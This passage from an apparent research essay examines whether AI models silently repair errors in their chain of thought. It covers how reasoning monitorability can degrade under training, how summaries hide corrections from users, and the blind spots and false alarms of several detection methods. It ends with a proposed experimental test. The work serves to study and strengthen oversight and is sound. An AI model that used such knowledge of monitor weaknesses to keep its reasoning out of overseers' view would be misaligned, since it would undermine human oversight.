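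OpenAI accidentally let some models' training rewards depend on their chains of thought, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have affected monitorability much. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* accepts much of that conclusion, and the reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This is reassuring about one accident, but a deliberate penalty on corrections could have a larger effect.

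The wording can also change without such a reward. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, although the company is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that favours reasoning that makes a reader less uncertain about what the model will output. The reward doesn't depend on particular phrases. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example through training that compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three, and the reasoning became more consistent with the output.

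Such a reward might discourage unacknowledged repair, because a trace that ends in $20 makes an answer of $18 harder to predict. A model could respond by correcting the trace, which is what an overseer wants, or by following the wrong trace to the wrong answer. Silent recovery fell when Phan and colleagues made R1-32B begin its answer with a phrase about relying on its thinking. Developers who train for consistency should therefore check that the model still recovers from planted errors.

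### When users see only a summary

Companies often show users a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the full trace to themselves. Suppose the trace contains "3 + 4 = 6, wait, that's 7" and the summary reads "Janet uses 7 eggs and sells the other 9". The repair is overt to the developer but covert to the user, who can't tell from the summary whether the model corrected an error in the trace, repaired one before writing it, or got the sum right the first time.

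Summaries also distort comparisons between models. In the rebus study, the recorded reasoning was more than a hundred times longer for Kimi K3 than for GPT-5.5. Counting corrections in those records would mostly measure how much reasoning each company discloses.

Outside evaluators may have uneven access as well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of those days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so when it measured how often Astra mentioned being tested, it compared the result with figures for the older GPT-5.5.

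Showing everyone the full trace would solve this problem. Korbak and colleagues note that users could then spot and report issues, but that developers might come under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe. They make no recommendation either way. A developer could instead keep the trace private and include each correction in the summary. An outside auditor would need to compare a sample of summaries with the full traces, since a summary could omit or invent corrections.

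### Comparing the detection methods

Each way of looking for covert repair needs different access and goes wrong in a different way:

| Method | Access needed | Repair it can catch | Typical false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking whether the written steps imply the answer | Full reasoning and final answer | Unacknowledged | The model skipped an obvious step, or the judge misread a correct one |
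| Resampling from a chosen step | Permission to continue the model's text many times | Unacknowledged | The model solves the problem afresh without noticing the error |
| Probes | Hidden states and labelled examples | Both kinds, if the labels separate repaired runs from error-free ones | A hard question, or planted text that looks unusual |
| Interventions | Ability to change hidden states | Both kinds, once another method has found a candidate | General damage that looks like the loss of a repair mechanism |
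| Layer-by-layer readings | Hidden states at every layer and the output weights | Pre-output | Ordinary narrowing from common words to the right one |

Checking the steps is the least demanding method and the only one that works on saved text alone. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a similar check, in which a language model rates reasoning for legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). The egg trace is legible, but it should score badly on coverage because its steps lead to $20 instead of the answer it gives.

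When silent corrections are rare, even a good checker's flags can be mostly wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 correct answers contain a silent correction, and the checker catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would find 80 real cases and raise 198 false alarms, so 29% of its flags would be right. Someone would have to read each flagged answer before counting it.

Resampling makes the check more informative. If nearly all of 100 continuations from the same wrong step reach the right answer, the recovery was not due to chance. But the model may have recalculated the answer, so researchers also need continuations from a version with the correct step for comparison.

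Methods that use hidden states are largely limited to developers and to researchers who work with open models, but they are practical. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system whose first layer is a set of probes on the model's activations. These probes look for misaligned behaviour, so a developer would need new labels to use them to detect repairs.

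Yuan and colleagues found that 65% of wrong solutions had both high stated confidence and a high error score from the probe. But much of the probe's success came from telling hard problems from easy ones, so an overseer who flagged solutions with both might spend most of the time reviewing correct answers to hard questions.

### A combined test

To show that a speaker repaired an error before saying it, speech researchers need an expected error that never appears and independent evidence that the speaker was about to make it. The taboo-word experiments got the two from different trials. With an open model, researchers can get both from the same run, then block the repair to see whether the error appears.

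A test for pre-output repair could start from the model's own mistakes:

1. Find a calculation that the model sometimes gets wrong in the same way. Sample many continuations from a sentence or two before the result, so that the wording and hidden states vary between runs.
2. Use some of the samples to choose the calculations and settings, and keep the rest for the results.
3. Among the remaining runs in which the model writes the right number, mark those in which the usual wrong number held a clear lead over several layers, according to both the logit lens and the tuned lens.
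4. Replace the later layers' output at that token with their average output on other text, and see whether the wrong number appears. Do the same in runs where the wrong number never led.

The second step prevents a mistake that Guan and colleagues found in their own evaluations. Monitorability seemed to fall late in one model's training, but by then few of the selected cases contained a real effect, and most of the rest had passed the filter by chance. They now use 60% of the samples to decide which cases to keep and the other 40% to score them. Evaluations of silent repairs need the same split because these repairs are rare.

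Suppose researchers mark 200 runs, and the wrong number appears in 120 of them after the replacement. It also appears in 20 of 200 unmarked runs. The difference is 100 runs, so the later layers seem to have prevented a specific error in about half of the marked runs.

This would still not show that the model detected an error, since those layers might just have finished the calculation. To test for detection, researchers could train a probe on errors the model did write and check whether the probe's signal rises in the marked runs before the right number becomes the most likely answer. They would then remove that signal. If the errors return more often than after removing a random signal of the same size, and the model can still do ordinary sums, the signal probably contributes to the repair.

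To study unacknowledged repairs, researchers would instead have to start by comparing a trace that has an error in one step with the same trace without the error. If the model redoes that step in its final answer more often when the error is present, they can look for a signal in the hidden states before the rewrite and remove the signal as before. People who don't know which version they are reading would judge whether the text acknowledges the mistake.

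The full procedure would be too slow for live monitoring. A developer could instead run it on a few hundred calculations for each new model, then use the results to estimate how many repairs of the same kind its text monitor misses.
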